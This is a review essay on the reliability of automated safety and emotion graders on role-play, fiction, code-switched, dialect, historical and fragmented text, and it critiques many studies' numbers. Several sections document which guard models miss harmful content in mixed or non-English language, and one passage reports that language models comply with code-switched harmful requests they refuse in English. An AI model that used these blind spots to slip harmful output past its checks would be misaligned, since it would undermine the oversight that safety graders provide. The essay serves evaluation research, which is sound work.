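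Akpinar and colleagues' LLM judge flagged 26.7% of the replies in AICompanionBench for claiming a physical body. Of the flagged replies, 77% contained actions between asterisks, compared with 25% of the others. The definition of such a claim covers statements such as "my hand is on your back", so a hug in a stage direction literally fits it. Whether the hug should count depends on whether the user takes it as a claim or as part of the role-play, and Akpinar and colleagues leave open whether the judge was right.

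Their trained classifiers flagged this behaviour less often, possibly because the researchers had excluded role-play requests when they generated the training data. The simplest classifier's precision, averaged over the behaviours, was 76% on held-out synthetic data and about 38% on the Replika chats. When an LLM judge double-checked its flags, precision fell less, from 86% on the synthetic data to 76% on the Replika chats. The Replika estimates are based on 100 hand-checked flags and have wide margins of error.

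Counting detections across turns doesn't remove such errors. In a separate set of 705 conversations, a detected behaviour recurred in the next reply 3.6 to 7.3 times as often as expected by chance. Akpinar and colleagues take this as support for tracking whole conversations. But a grader that misreads a character's habit of narrating hugs will do so in reply after reply, so false alarms would also recur.

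Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, left out role-play for a different reason. They looked for signs that people depended too heavily on the companion in chats donated by users of Character.AI and Replika. They removed the 41 transcripts, out of 155, that consisted entirely of role-played stories, because a user's words in such stories may not express the user's own feelings. In the remaining 114, human coders, who agreed fairly well, found signs of overreliance in 63% of the conversations but in only 9.8% of the users' turns, so a grader that samples a few turns would often miss them.

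Language models that saw up to five turns on either side detected 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily in at least one setup. These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the best of many setups on the same data. Of the 12 behaviours, the models were worst at detecting users who treated the AI as a genuine companion with experiences of its own. For example, one user who asked the AI about its "life as a spy" may have been playing along, so some ambiguity remained even after the researchers removed pure storytelling. Removing it also meant that the study could not measure the detectors' accuracy on role-play.

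### Who gets flagged

Deng and colleagues found that automated moderation flagged a smaller share of exchanges with more vulnerable users, who might be expected to have the most flags if flags measured harm to users. For a week, 102 adults talked to characters modelled on popular ones from Character.AI. The researchers screened all 17,305 exchanges with OpenAI's moderation service, and two researchers reviewed the flagged ones. Among the 57 participants with low scores for depression, loneliness and anxiety, 24% of exchanges were flagged. In the three more vulnerable groups, the rate was between 6% and 11%.

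Violence and harassment account for about 97% of the flags. In one flagged exchange, a participant gleefully beheads an enemy alongside a demon from a manga series. In the paper's example of harassment, a superhero compares the rich to "fat cats" in an alley, but nobody in the conversation is being harassed. The healthier participants may have enjoyed more fight scenes. The vulnerable groups had only 10 to 23 members each, so a few people could have shifted a group's rate. Still, an app that used the number of flags to decide whom to check on would mostly have picked people who were doing fine.

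### Llama Guard 4 on villains

A very low flag rate can be just as hard to interpret. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, found that language models play immoral characters less faithfully than moral ones. Their method strengthens a villain's immoral traits while the model is writing. To check that it did not make the output dangerous, they ran Llama Guard 4 on each utterance, with the earlier turns as context. The flagged share of immoral characters' utterances rose from 0.30% to 0.69% with one model and from 0.22% to 0.50% with another. They conclude that the method amplifies fictional traits rather than harmful content that someone could act on.

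That may be right. The scenes were conversations between language models, so the villains had no real person to threaten or manipulate, and villains seldom explain how to make a weapon. But nobody labelled the utterances, so the grader's false negative rate on them is unknown. The flagged share more than doubled when the villains became nastier, so Llama Guard 4 was at least somewhat sensitive to the change, but a grader that catches only a small, steady fraction of harmful lines would show the same increase.

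If a grader raises no false alarms, the true rate of harmful texts is the flagged rate divided by the share of harmful texts it catches. Llama Guard 3 caught 23% of the unsafe items in CompanionSafe. If Llama Guard 4 caught the same share in these scenes, a flagged rate of 0.69% would mean a true rate of roughly 3%. Llama Guard 4 is a newer model and the texts are different, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

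Two inexpensive checks would narrow this down. The researchers could insert known harmful lines, such as working instructions spoken in character, and count how many the grader catches. They could also have people read a random sample of the utterances it passed. If a sample of 300 contained nothing harmful, the true rate of harmful lines among passed utterances would be below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Both checks would apply only to scenes without a live user. As Jun and colleagues acknowledge, a person could steer an immoral character towards harmful ends, and grading one utterance at a time can't detect persuasion that builds up over a long conversation.

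## Emotion classifiers on literary and conversational text

Studies of AI-written stories and companion chats often report emotion scores as well as safety labels. A researcher might use an emotion classifier to check whether a chatbot sounds caring or whether a model's stories lack tension. But emotions belong to particular people, and a text can involve several people who feel different things.

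### Whose emotion a score reports

Take this invented passage:

> "Happy birthday, darling!" sang Ruth, and she lit all nine candles. Nobody had sat in the chair opposite since March.

| Whose emotion | Emotion here | How a researcher could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The writer's | Satisfaction at having thought of the chair | Ask the writer |
| The character's | Grief | Ask people who have read the whole story |
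| The reader's | Pity | Ask readers what they feel |
| Conventionally tied to the words | Joy | Look at how people normally use "happy", "darling" and "sang" |

A classifier that processes each sentence separately would probably label the first joyful and the second neutral. Those labels fit the wording but miss Ruth's grief.

Even a plain sentence can involve two emotions. In *Modeling Protagonist Emotions for Emotion-Aware Storytelling*, Brahman and Chaturvedi (2020) give the example "My boss was very angry and decided to fire me", where the general emotion is anger but the narrator is upset. They built a classifier for the main character's emotions and trained it first on tweets, then on five-sentence stories. Human judges agreed with 70% of its labels on 250 sentences, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five labels.

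*GoodNewsEveryone* (2019) reviews earlier work in which annotators agreed with each other more when they took the reader's perspective.

Readers are not very good at identifying the emotion a writer expressed. For *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) collected 7,200 social-media posts with images and had the writers label the emotions they had expressed. Three readers labelled each of 1,440 posts. Individual readers' labels matched the writer's with a macro-F1 of 0.47 and one another's with 0.57, so the readers partly shared an interpretation that differed from the writer's.

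In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had writers label the emotions in 729 of their own posts, choosing from 28 labels. Measured against those labels, annotators who shared the writer's age group, gender and race reached a macro-F1 of 0.32, other annotators reached 0.28, and language models from 2023 and 2024 reached 0.40. In the customer-service chats of *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), participants' own labels and outsiders' labels had a Krippendorff's alpha of only about 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

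Researchers can't check an emotion label on a language model's text by asking the model what it felt, as they can with a human writer, because the answer would be more generated text, shaped by the same training. A model will also write both a grieving widow and a cheerful salesman if a user asks for them. An emotion label on a model's text can't settle the open question of whether models have anything like emotions. It can still describe the wording, a character or the likely effect on readers, as long as the researcher says which.

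### GoEmotions as the common source

Many emotion classifiers are trained on *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of 58,009 Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral". The comments are 3 to 30 words long, counting punctuation marks as words. Three raters labelled each comment, and two more did so if the first three had no emotion in common. All 82 raters were native English speakers from India.

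The raters' task was to label the emotions that the writer expressed, but they had to rely on the wording because they couldn't see the writer's name, the forum or the rest of the conversation. At least two raters agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, and at least three agreed for 31%.

The original classifier, a fine-tuned BERT model, had a macro-F1 of 0.46. It did best on emotions that people tend to express with a stock word.

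| Label | Word most typical of it | Strength of the link | F1 in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | thanks | 75 | 0.86 |
| Amusement | lol | 66 | 0.80 |
| Love | love | 76 | 0.78 |
| Sadness | sad | 31 | 0.49 |
| Nervousness | nervous | 8 | 0.35 |
| Relief | glad | 5 | 0.15 |
| Grief | died | 6 | 0.00 |

*The strength of the link is a z-score. Demszky and colleagues treat values above 3 as highly significant.*

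Some emotions scored low partly because they were rare in the data, where admiration was 30 times as common as grief. Even so, the classifier had an F1 of zero for grief, Ruth's emotion, on the kind of text it was trained on.

More recent results are only moderately better. Öhman and Koufakou (2026, *Fear Is Not Always Fear*) trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that is small by current standards, on GoEmotions. The model's F1 averaged 0.57 over anger, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, compared with 0.51 for the same five labels in the 2020 results.

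Label errors may be part of the problem. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, had its workers check 1,000 random GoEmotions comments, and they judged 308 labels wrong (The Next Web, 2022). One was a negative label on an excited cheer containing a swear word. However, Surge AI had a commercial interest in the result, and its workers, like the original annotators, couldn't know what the commenters had felt. Öhman and Koufakou used a language model to help revise suspicious labels in their training data, but this brought no consistent improvement.

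### Labels with the same name

Two classifiers with a "fear" label can apply it at very different rates. Öhman and Koufakou compared GoEmotions with XED, a dataset of film subtitles, and BRIGHTER, a dataset of social-media posts. They trained one language model with a separate final layer for each dataset, so every text received three scores for each emotion. On the same 2,765 texts, the BRIGHTER layer labelled 71% as fearful and the GoEmotions layer labelled 8%.

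The two layers ranked the texts in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. They differed mainly in how high their scores were, largely because fear was much more common in one training set than in the other. A researcher could therefore use either classifier to find the most fearful texts in a collection, but not to report what share of the collection is fearful.

For surprise, even the layers' rankings of the texts differed. The XED layer scored "My eye is black, my head hurts, but I'm happy, I won" higher for surprise than 77% of the texts, while the BRIGHTER layer scored it higher than only 5%. Öhman and Koufakou also compared tweets from 2016 and 2017. The layers' average surprise scores all changed in the same direction between the two years. But when the researchers converted the scores to ranks, which removes differences in scale, surprise was higher in 2016 according to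 the BRIGHTER layer and in 2017 according to the XED layer. Human labels showed no clear difference between the years.

### Emotions that characters show through their bodies

Novelists often avoid emotion words. *A Survey on Sentiment and Emotion Analysis for Computational Literary Studies* (Kim and Klinger, 2018) cites an analysis of Kafka's *The Trial* in which a judge conveys the verdict by refusing a handshake. Such a scene contains few cues for a classifier that relies on words like "sad" and "thanks".

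Kim and Klinger (2019) later counted non-verbal signs of emotion in 19 fan-fiction stories and one story by James Joyce, in *An Analysis of Emotion Communication Channels in Fan Fiction*. Of the 1,966 passages where a character feels an emotion, 652 (33%) describe such a sign, which could be a facial expression, a tone of voice, a gesture or a bodily sensation. For example, "stormed back out" indicates anger and "opened her arms" indicates trust. These signs appear in 48% of the passages involving anger and 46% of those involving joy, but only 9% of those involving disgust.

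A word-based classifier could miss more or less than 33% of emotions, because some of these descriptions also name the emotion, as in "smiled nervously", and some of the other 67% may convey it through events alone. The 33% is also a rough count, because two annotators marking the same sentences had an F1 with each other of between 45% and 59%.

The choice of classifier can change the results on novels considerably. *The BamNLP Emotion Hub* (2026) ran two of its models on 1.76 million paragraphs from 1,690 English novels. The general model found an emotion in 82% of the paragraphs, and the model for literature in 65%. Without human labels for these paragraphs, it is hard to tell which figure is more accurate.

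People don't agree much about such passages either. *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts* (2025) reports an agreement (alpha) of 0.35 among people who rated how positive or negative sentences from fiction were. Agreement was no better for letters, blogs, essays or news. Scores from two common dictionary-based tools correlated with the human ratings of fiction at 0.37 and 0.43.

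### A Reddit classifier adapted to short stories

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used emotion scores to test whether the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant makes its fiction flatter. They cut off 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker* at four points and had successive versions of OLMo, an open model with 32 billion parameters, continue them. A classifier then gave each sentence one emotion label. It labelled 41% of sentences in the human continuations as surprise, curiosity or conflict, compared with 21% in the final model's. It labelled 29% of the human sentences as neutral, compared with 45% of the final model's.

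They adapted a GoEmotions classifier because its labels came from Reddit and their texts were literary. They had GPT-5.5 label 12,000 sentences from other literary prose and fine-tuned the classifier on 10,000 of them. They also merged the 28 labels into four families: surprise and curiosity, conflict, neutral, and other. On 1,000 held-out sentences, the adapted classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.62 and put 66% of the sentences in the right family. The validation does not include a score for the original classifier, so the benefit of the adaptation is unknown.

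These figures measure agreement with GPT-5.5. Three people also labelled 1,000 sentences. The main text presents their kappa of 0.68 as a check of the classifier against human labels, but according to the appendix it measures their agreement with GPT-5.5. The classifier's agreement with people could well be lower, because the classifier reproduces GPT-5.5's labels imperfectly.

The classifier caught only 53% of the sentences with surprise or curiosity and 52% of those with conflict. Li, Zhu and colleagues conclude that it undercounts these emotions. However, their precision figures cover only 877 of the 1,000 test sentences. The classifier wrongly put 123 "other" sentences in one of the three main families, which is exactly the number missing, so the precision figures seem to leave out these false alarms. GPT-5.5 put 304 sentences in the surprise and conflict families. The classifier put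 223 there if the missing false alarms are excluded and up to 346 if they are included, so it may not undercount these emotions.

### When equal errors cancel out

Li, Zhu and colleagues argue that the classifier's errors can't have created the gap between human and AI stories. The same classifier scored both, so in their view its errors can only make the two look more alike. To see why, let π be the true share of sentences with the emotions in question, r the share of those sentences that the classifier catches, and f its false positive rate on the rest. Then

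observed share = rπ + f(1 − π) = f + (r − f)π

If r and f are the same for human and AI text, subtracting one observed share from the other gives

observed gap = (r − f) × true gap

For any classifier that does better than chance, r − f is between 0 and 1, so the measured gap is smaller than the true gap but in the same direction. When Li, Zhu and colleagues simulated their classifier's errors, a true gap of about 20 points shrank to about 10.

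The algebra is right, but the same classifier may have a different r and f on different kinds of text. The test sentences included none of the models' continuations, so the error rates on those are unknown. The classifier that Rohrbacher and colleagues used to study setting in AI-written stories was about 20 points less accurate on one model's German stories than on the others'.

Error rates can differ even if the classifier treats each type of sentence the same way in both sources. Suppose it catches 80% of the emotions a text names and 30% of those a text conveys through gesture. Human writers name 30% of their characters' emotions, a model names 70%, and both convey the rest through gesture. Then r is 45% for the human stories and 65% for the AI stories. If 40% of the sentences in both are truly emotional and there are no false alarms, the classifier will report 18% for the human stories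 and 26% for the AI stories. In this example the error would hide flattening, but it would exaggerate flattening if the model relied more on gesture than human writers do.

Li, Zhu and colleagues also recalculated the shares using the classifier's probabilities instead of its top label. The gap narrowed only slightly, to 41% versus 24%. This rules out an effect of where the classifier draws the line between labels, but the recalculated shares will be wrong too if its probabilities are less accurate for AI text.

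Unequal errors would have to be large to explain the whole result. If we ignore false alarms, the classifier would have to catch emotions only half as often in the final model's text as in human text. Li, Zhu and colleagues also found a drop in three other model families when they compared raw models with their assistant versions. So the direction of the finding is fairly credible, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

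The result for the raw OLMo model is weaker evidence. The classifier assigned 79% of the raw model's sentences to surprise, curiosity or conflict, nearly twice the human share. But those sentences came from a model that averaged about 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 for the human writers and 15 for the final model. A longer sentence has more chances to express an emotion, so the high figure may partly reflect sentence length.

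### Emotion scores for chatbots

Several recent studies have applied GoEmotions classifiers to companion chats. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) scores every turn of conversations between users and chatbots, and justifies its choice of classifier by saying that its data is similar to the Reddit comments in GoEmotions. This similarity is a reason to expect reasonable accuracy, but it doesn't measure the error rate. It also applies less well to the chatbots' turns than to the users', because Reddit users didn't write the chatbots' turns.

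*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* applies a GoEmotions model to Replika's replies and to messages from simulated users. The most frequent labels for the simulated users were neutral (19%), approval (17%) and desire (13%). Because these users were simulated, the labels can describe the wording or the persona but not anyone's feelings. "Caring" was the second most frequent label for Replika, which the paper interprets as a tendency to be supportive. The original GoEmotions classifier's precision for "caring" was 0.30 on Reddit comments, so someone would need to check a sample of Replika's replies before relying on that result.

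Other studies give an LLM judge a definition of what to look for. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) measures "emotional distress" in language models, which it defines as explicit expressions of frustration, despair and similar language. The researchers set tasks, some of them impossible, and rejected the model's answers over several turns. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 4,000 replies per model from 0 to 10. The paper prints randomly sampled quotes for each level, so readers can see what language each score represents. The definition covers only wording, so a judge can apply it without knowing whether the model feels anything. However, the quotes alone don't give an error rate, and a judge could still misread a reply in which the model plays a despairing character.

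*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes classifiers that prompt a language model with specific questions about a message. One question is whether the assistant used a pet name, which anyone can verify from the message. Another is whether the user is seeking companionship or relief from loneliness, which only the user can confirm. Someone role-playing a lonely lighthouse keeper could trigger the second classifier without being lonely.

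## Code-switching, dialect and fragmented text

Bilingual people often use both of their languages in one sentence, which linguists call code-switching. Other people write in a dialect, leave sentences unfinished or quote from old books. The form of such text differs from most graders' training data, but its meaning may be ordinary. For example, a request for a bread recipe is harmless in English, in Hindi spelled with Latin letters and in a mixture of the two.

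If only the form of a text changes, its correct label stays the same, so the change is a covariate shift. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) checked this for translated text in *PolyGuard*, while building a guard model for 17 languages. For each of the 16 languages other than English, people labelled 50 texts as harmful or safe, both in English and in translation. The majority labels for the two versions almost always matched (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94), although the same people labelled both versions, which probably made the labels more consistent.

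Dialect and fragments fit this description less neatly. The same word can be an insult from one speaker and a friendly greeting from another, and a fragment may lack the part that would make its meaning clear.

### How a grader misreads unfamiliar language

Most language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word like "idiot" may be a single token, while "idi0t" splits into pieces that rarely appeared together in the grader's training data. The survey *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in languages such as Hindi, because their spelling varies widely when people type them in Latin letters.

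Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LIONGUARD 2*, measured how odd spellings affect safety classifiers on texts in Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, which mixes in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They made five copies of each text and randomly changed letters, capitals and punctuation. The F1 of OpenAI's moderation service dropped from 64.0 to 52.2 (out of 100), although the texts' meaning had not changed. LionGuard 2, their own classifier, lost only 1.5 points. Its predecessor gained almost six, possibly because it flagged more of the noisy texts and so missed fewer harmful ones.

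A grader may also work much better in one of the languages than in the other. A grader that can process only English will probably flag the invented sentence "Ich würde nie hit a woman" ("I would never hit a woman"). The same grader would miss the insult in "Our new neighbour is a Miststück", because the only rude word is German.

Some guard models detect very little toxic text outside English. On collections of toxic text, Kumar and colleagues found that MD Judge flagged 68% of the English items, 6% of the Ukrainian ones and 1% of the Thai ones. DuoGuard flagged 94% of the English items, 1% of the Ukrainian ones and 9% of the Thai ones. The collections may define toxicity differently, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

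Fragments cause a different problem because they lack context. "Add the second one slowly and keep the window open" could come from instructions for mixing glue or for making a poisonous gas, and a larger vocabulary would not help a grader tell which.

### Mixed-language requests

Kumar and colleagues compared 11 graders, including three versions of PolyGuard, on two datasets. The first, CSRT (Code-Switching Red-Teaming), contains mixed-language requests meant to provoke harmful replies, and they also used English versions of these requests. The second, Aegis, was available in English, in translation and in code-switched form.

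| Grader | CSRT, English | CSRT, mixed | Aegis, English | Aegis, translated | Aegis, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD Judge | 91 | 50 | 83 | 43 | 74 |
| DuoGuard | 89 | 53 | 83 | 59 | 73 |
| Perspective | 54 | 33 | 31 | 26 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 78 | 66 | 61 | 52 | 59 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 91 | 81 | 84 | 75 | 80 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 83 | 74 | 73 | 64 | 68 |
| PolyGuard (Qwen version) | 94 | 89 | 88 | 83 | 85 |
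| Google's moderation service | 83 | 82 | 75 | 74 | 73 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80 | 80 | 67 | 62 | 67 |

*F1 for unsafe text, out of 100. CSRT scores use the first of two sets of automatic labels. DuoGuard's CSRT scores appear in the wrong columns in the paper, and the table corrects this.*

On CSRT, most graders scored considerably lower when requests mixed languages. Kumar and colleagues name Llama Guard 3 as the only exception, but Google's service lost only about one point. Llama Guard 3's score held steady, but Google's service, Aegis-Defensive and all three versions of PolyGuard scored higher on the mixed requests.

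Apart from PolyGuard, MD Judge had the highest F1 on the English requests and nearly the lowest on the mixed ones. If it raised no false alarms, its scores mean it caught 84% of the harmful English requests but only a third of the mixed ones. An evaluator who chose a grader by its English score would have picked one of the worst for mixed-language text.

On Aegis, by contrast, nearly every grader did better on mixed text than on fully translated text, though usually worse than on English. This is probably because mixed text keeps some English words, which a mainly English grader can recognize. Google's service was the exception, scoring lowest on mixed text, but its three scores were within two points of each other. CSRT may be harder because its requests can combine many languages, including some with little training data.

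These scores mostly measure how often graders miss harmful content. CSRT consists of requests designed to elicit harmful responses, so a grader that flagged every mixed-language message would score well on it. The dataset can't show how often a grader would wrongly flag a harmless conversation, such as a Spanish-English chat about a birthday party. Its labels also come from other models, not people.

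Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, give three reasons why graders are unreliable on code-switched text: little mixed-language training data, tokenisers that split mixed-language text badly, and few datasets for testing. They did not pool results across studies, so their survey can't be used to tell how much each reason contributes. Tokenisers are probably not the whole explanation, because Perspective's newer model works with characters instead of tokens and its F1 on CSRT still fell from 54 to 33.

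### Singapore's mixed English

LionGuard 2 shows how much local training data can help. Tan and colleagues built it for the Singapore government, which uses it to check chatbot inputs and outputs. A general OpenAI model converts each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a small classifier uses those numbers to classify the text. The training set has only 26,207 texts, most of them comments from Singaporean forums.

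On the Singlish part of RabakBench, a benchmark for Singapore, LionGuard 2 had an F1 of 88.1, while the graders from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI scored between 55 and 70. But LionGuard 2 uses the same harm categories as RabakBench, and the other graders were not designed for those categories. Tan and colleagues matched the categories as well as they could, but some of the gap may still come from different definitions of harm rather than from unfamiliar language.

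Further training on Singlish raised Llama Guard 3's F1 from 55.2 to 89.8, slightly above LionGuard 2's score, so the model's size was not the main obstacle. This experiment also doesn't show whether the gain came from learning the language or the definitions, because the local examples taught both. The misspelling test is better evidence that the form of a text matters, because it changed only the spelling.

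Tan and colleagues also compared training data for their classifier. Its average F1 was 80.3 when trained only on Singaporean comments, 45.3 with only public English datasets and 81.5 with both. Machine-translated examples made the classifier worse. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o-mini, which did the translation, either softened the toxic comments or misunderstood them.

Local training did not make LionGuard 2 better than other graders on every test. On a general English dataset from OpenAI, it scored 70.5, compared with 82.2 for Llama Guard 3. On Tamil, which was scarce in its training data, it scored 66.6, while Llama Guard 4 and Google's grader scored about 73. OpenAI's moderation service scored 7.4 on the same Tamil texts, so an evaluator could easily mistake its lack of flags for evidence that the texts were safe.

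### Models that comply and graders that misread

Many studies of code-switching and safety measure whether a model complies with a harmful request, not whether a grader understands mixed-language text. Gupta and colleagues' survey of code-mixing reports that language models often comply with mixed-language requests that they would refuse in English, and that compliance rises with the number of languages in a request. The original CSRT study also measured compliance, but Kumar and colleagues used its requests to test graders.

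If a study uses an automated grader to count harmful replies, its result depends on both how often the model gives harmful replies and how often the grader catches them. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 10% of English requests and 20% of mixed-language ones, and answers in the same style as the request. If the grader catches 80% of the harmful English replies and 50% of the harmful mixed-language ones, with no false alarms, the study will report 8% and 10%, so a doubling of the true rate will look like a small increase. If the true rate were 10% for both, the study would report 8% and 5%, and code-switching would seem to make the model safer.

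The second effect disappears if the model answers a mixed-language request in plain English, because the grader then scores ordinary English. Studies should therefore report the language of the replies as well as the requests.

Researchers can measure misreading alone by writing the same replies in English and in mixed language, having bilingual people label both versions, and comparing the grader's error rates. In their survey, Gupta and colleagues recommend matched comparisons like this for code-mixed text in general. They also advise checking LLM judges against bilingual raters, because a judge may favour fluent text in a single language. Even a judge that handles both languages may miss recent slang unless the prompt defines it.

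### African American English

African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, has its own grammar and vocabulary. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) summarises research on how graders treat it. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) and Sap and colleagues (2019) reported racial bias in hate-speech detection. This bias is related to the identity-term bias that makes graders flag the word "gay", but it can affect a text that mentions no group.

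Later research looked for the cause in the training labels. Sap and colleagues (2022) and Goyal and colleagues (2022) found that annotators' identities and beliefs affect what they call toxic. If annotators who don't speak a dialect mark its ordinary expressions as offensive, a grader trained on their labels will learn to do the same. If similar people label the test set, the grader's false alarms will be scored as correct. More examples would not fix this unless people who know the dialect label them.

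In 2024, Resende and colleagues still found that many toxicity graders were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. In 2026, Dan and colleagues listed false alarms on dialect as an unsolved problem. Neither survey gives a current error rate for LLM judges, so it is unclear how much of the bias found in older classifiers remains in LLM judges.

Careful annotation doesn't always produce a clear label. Bell and colleagues labelled one clip "cannot say" because it contained a word that some speakers use as a racist slur and others use with each other as a familiar form of address, and they had agreed not to guess who was speaking. An automated grader given only the words has no better basis for a verdict.

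### Perspective's higher scores for German

Perspective's scores for German were too high, even though German is a standard language with plenty of written text and Perspective officially supports it. Nogara and colleagues compared German tweets with their English translations and found that a moderator using the usual threshold of 0.7 would remove ten times as many tweets in German as in English. Across all thresholds, the median increase was about 430%.

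Nogara and colleagues also translated Italian tweets into English to check whether machine translation had softened the insults. The Italian tweets' scores hardly changed (a median difference of −0.006), while German tweets scored 0.085 higher than their English translations. When they translated Italian tweets into German, the German versions again scored higher. Softened translations therefore can't explain most of the gap.

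A few values, identical to eight decimal places, also made up more than 10% of all the German scores, which suggests a technical fault in the model. The researchers looked for a trigger but didn't find one. The pattern was similar in tweets with and without letters such as ä and ü, and in tweets with and without the words most typical of the repeated scores.

Nogara and colleagues also report that the gap between German and English scores was larger for tweets with higher German scores, with a correlation of 0.9. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they calculated the gap by subtracting the English score from the German one. Most English scores were close to zero, so the gap would rise with the German score almost automatically.

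The scores date from 2022 and 2023, and later versions of Perspective may behave differently. Still, a grader can be either too lenient or too strict with unfamiliar language. MD Judge passed nearly all toxic Ukrainian and Thai texts, while Perspective flagged too many German texts. An evaluator can't know which error to expect without testing the grader on the language in question.

### Old books and badly scanned pages

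Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, found false alarms on historical text while trying to filter a collection of public-domain books and newspapers for training language models. Most of the texts were from the 18th and 19th centuries, and the software that converted the scanned pages to text often introduced errors. The researchers ran an existing toxicity classifier, based on the language model RoBERTa and trained on modern web text, and looked at passages with very high scores.

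| Passage | Toxicity score | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| An account of a drunken man who murders his mother | 0.99 | Violent events and a quoted threat |
| Biblical rules about food and tithes | 0.99 | Archaic wording |
| Inscriptions on French church bells | 0.97 | French, capital letters and scanning errors |

The first passage depicts violence without endorsing it, like a murder scene in a detective novel. The other two contain nothing a modern reader would call abusive. Arnett and colleagues also noticed that the classifier tended to give higher scores to text with many capital letters or with words like "fear" and "army".

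These are hand-picked examples of high scores, so they can't show how often the classifier was wrong. The explanations for the scores are also guesses. The French passage differs from the training data in at least three ways, and nobody tested these differences one at a time. Someone could test the explanations by putting the inscriptions in ordinary capitalisation, correcting the scanning errors and rewriting the Bible passage in modern English, then scoring each version.

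Some old text is hateful, so an evaluator can't simply treat old text more leniently. Arnett and colleagues gave one newspaper report about a Black candidate for Congress the highest score for racism. The usual meaning of a word can also change. In one collection of old newspapers, "bitch" always referred to a dog or another animal, so a filter based on a list of rude words would have removed harmless articles.

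Their solution was Celadon, a new classifier trained on about 640,000 passages from the same collection. It rates each passage from 0 to 3 for violence and four kinds of discrimination. Its violence ratings matched those of the language model Llama 3.1, which served as the reference, on 80% of the test passages, or about 74% when rare levels are given more weight. People had labelled only 15 passages to guide the choice of Llama 3.1 and the instructions it was given. Llama 3.1 was very sensitive to descriptions of violence, so Celadon may have learned the same tendency.

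### Speech transcripts

Transcripts of speech contain unfinished sentences, and transcription software adds mistakes. Bell and colleagues tested whether these mistakes cause graders to flag harmless mentions of social groups. They labelled 1,954 short clips in English and Spanish and corrected the transcripts, 21% of which were inaccurate. They then ran three text-based graders on the original and corrected versions.

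Correcting the transcripts raised the graders' F1 slightly but hardly changed their false positive rates on clips that mentioned a group, so most of the bias came from the graders rather than from transcription. Bell and colleagues caution that this may not hold for languages with much less accurate transcription. They did no significance tests because they considered the study exploratory.

Access to the audio seemed to reduce false alarms. Two versions of the MuTox grader were both trained on speech and text, but the one that received only transcripts had more false alarms when a clip mentioned a group than the one that also received the audio. Tone of voice may have supplied information missing from the words. However, Detoxify, which uses only text, also had few false alarms, so audio isn't the only way to avoid them.

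The clips lasted only 2 to 8 seconds, and some were too short for people to label. The annotators agreed that 40 clips were impossible to judge and could not agree on eight more. In one, a speaker tells a group that they need to have a talk and then swears at them, possibly as a joke. In another, a Spanish speaker says that if he defeats and kills a man, the listeners will be his people's servants. This closely matches Goliath's challenge in the Bible, but the annotators disagreed about whether it was toxic.

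Detoxify and the audio version of MuTox flagged none of these 48 clips, while the other two graders flagged some. Bell and colleagues count those flags as false positives, which is reasonable for a moderator who wants to remove only clearly toxic speech. But the clips have no correct label, so the flags aren't errors in the usual sense.

### Fragmented outputs from language models

Language models can also produce fragmented text, for example when a reply reaches a length limit, an attack garbles it, or a user asks for rough notes. Very little direct evidence exists on how well safety graders handle such outputs. The studies of scanned books and speech clips used text by people, which was fragmented for other reasons.

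The closest evidence on AI-written text comes from Rohrbacher and colleagues' classifier, which identifies setting in stories and doesn't grade safety. One model's broken German sentences often caused the classifier to make errors.

Clinical research offers a looser analogy. In *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening*, Taherinezhad, Momeni Nezhad and colleagues (2025) trained language models to detect dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture. In a test set of 71 speakers, a fine-tuned GPT-4o misclassified eight of the 36 healthy speakers as impaired. Two of these errors involved faulty transcripts, one missing and one unrelated to what the person had said. The other six speakers differed from the correctly classified healthy ones in how often they hesitated or repeated themselves.

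The evidence that hesitation causes these errors is weak. A fine-tuned Llama model made six such errors, and the researchers attribute many of them to hesitation and repetition in a chart, but their statistical test found no clear difference on those measures. They tested 25 features of the transcripts and accepted any with a p-value below 0.10, so two or three would pass by chance in each comparison. Hesitation can also be a sign of dementia but has no bearing on whether a text is harmful, so a safety grader might respond to it much less, or not at all.

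A direct test would take fairly little work. Researchers could take complete replies that people have already labelled, cut them off at various points, have people label the shortened versions, and then run the grader on them. The new labels are essential because a reply that ends before the dangerous step may no longer be harmful. Labellers would also need a "cannot say" option, as in Bell and colleagues' study, so that researchers could separate the grader's mistakes from fragments that nobody could judge.

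## Inter-coder reliability and what agreement can establish

People sometimes disagree about how to label a line of fan fiction or a six-second clip. Before evaluators blame a grader for misreading unusual text, they need evidence that people can read it consistently. Social scientists call this consistency inter-coder reliability, and they have a standard procedure for checking it in content analysis, where they sort material such as newspaper articles or interviews into categories.

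### The coding procedure

1. The researchers write a codebook, which defines each label, gives examples and explains how to decide borderline cases.
2. They train the coders on practice texts and go over the mistakes.
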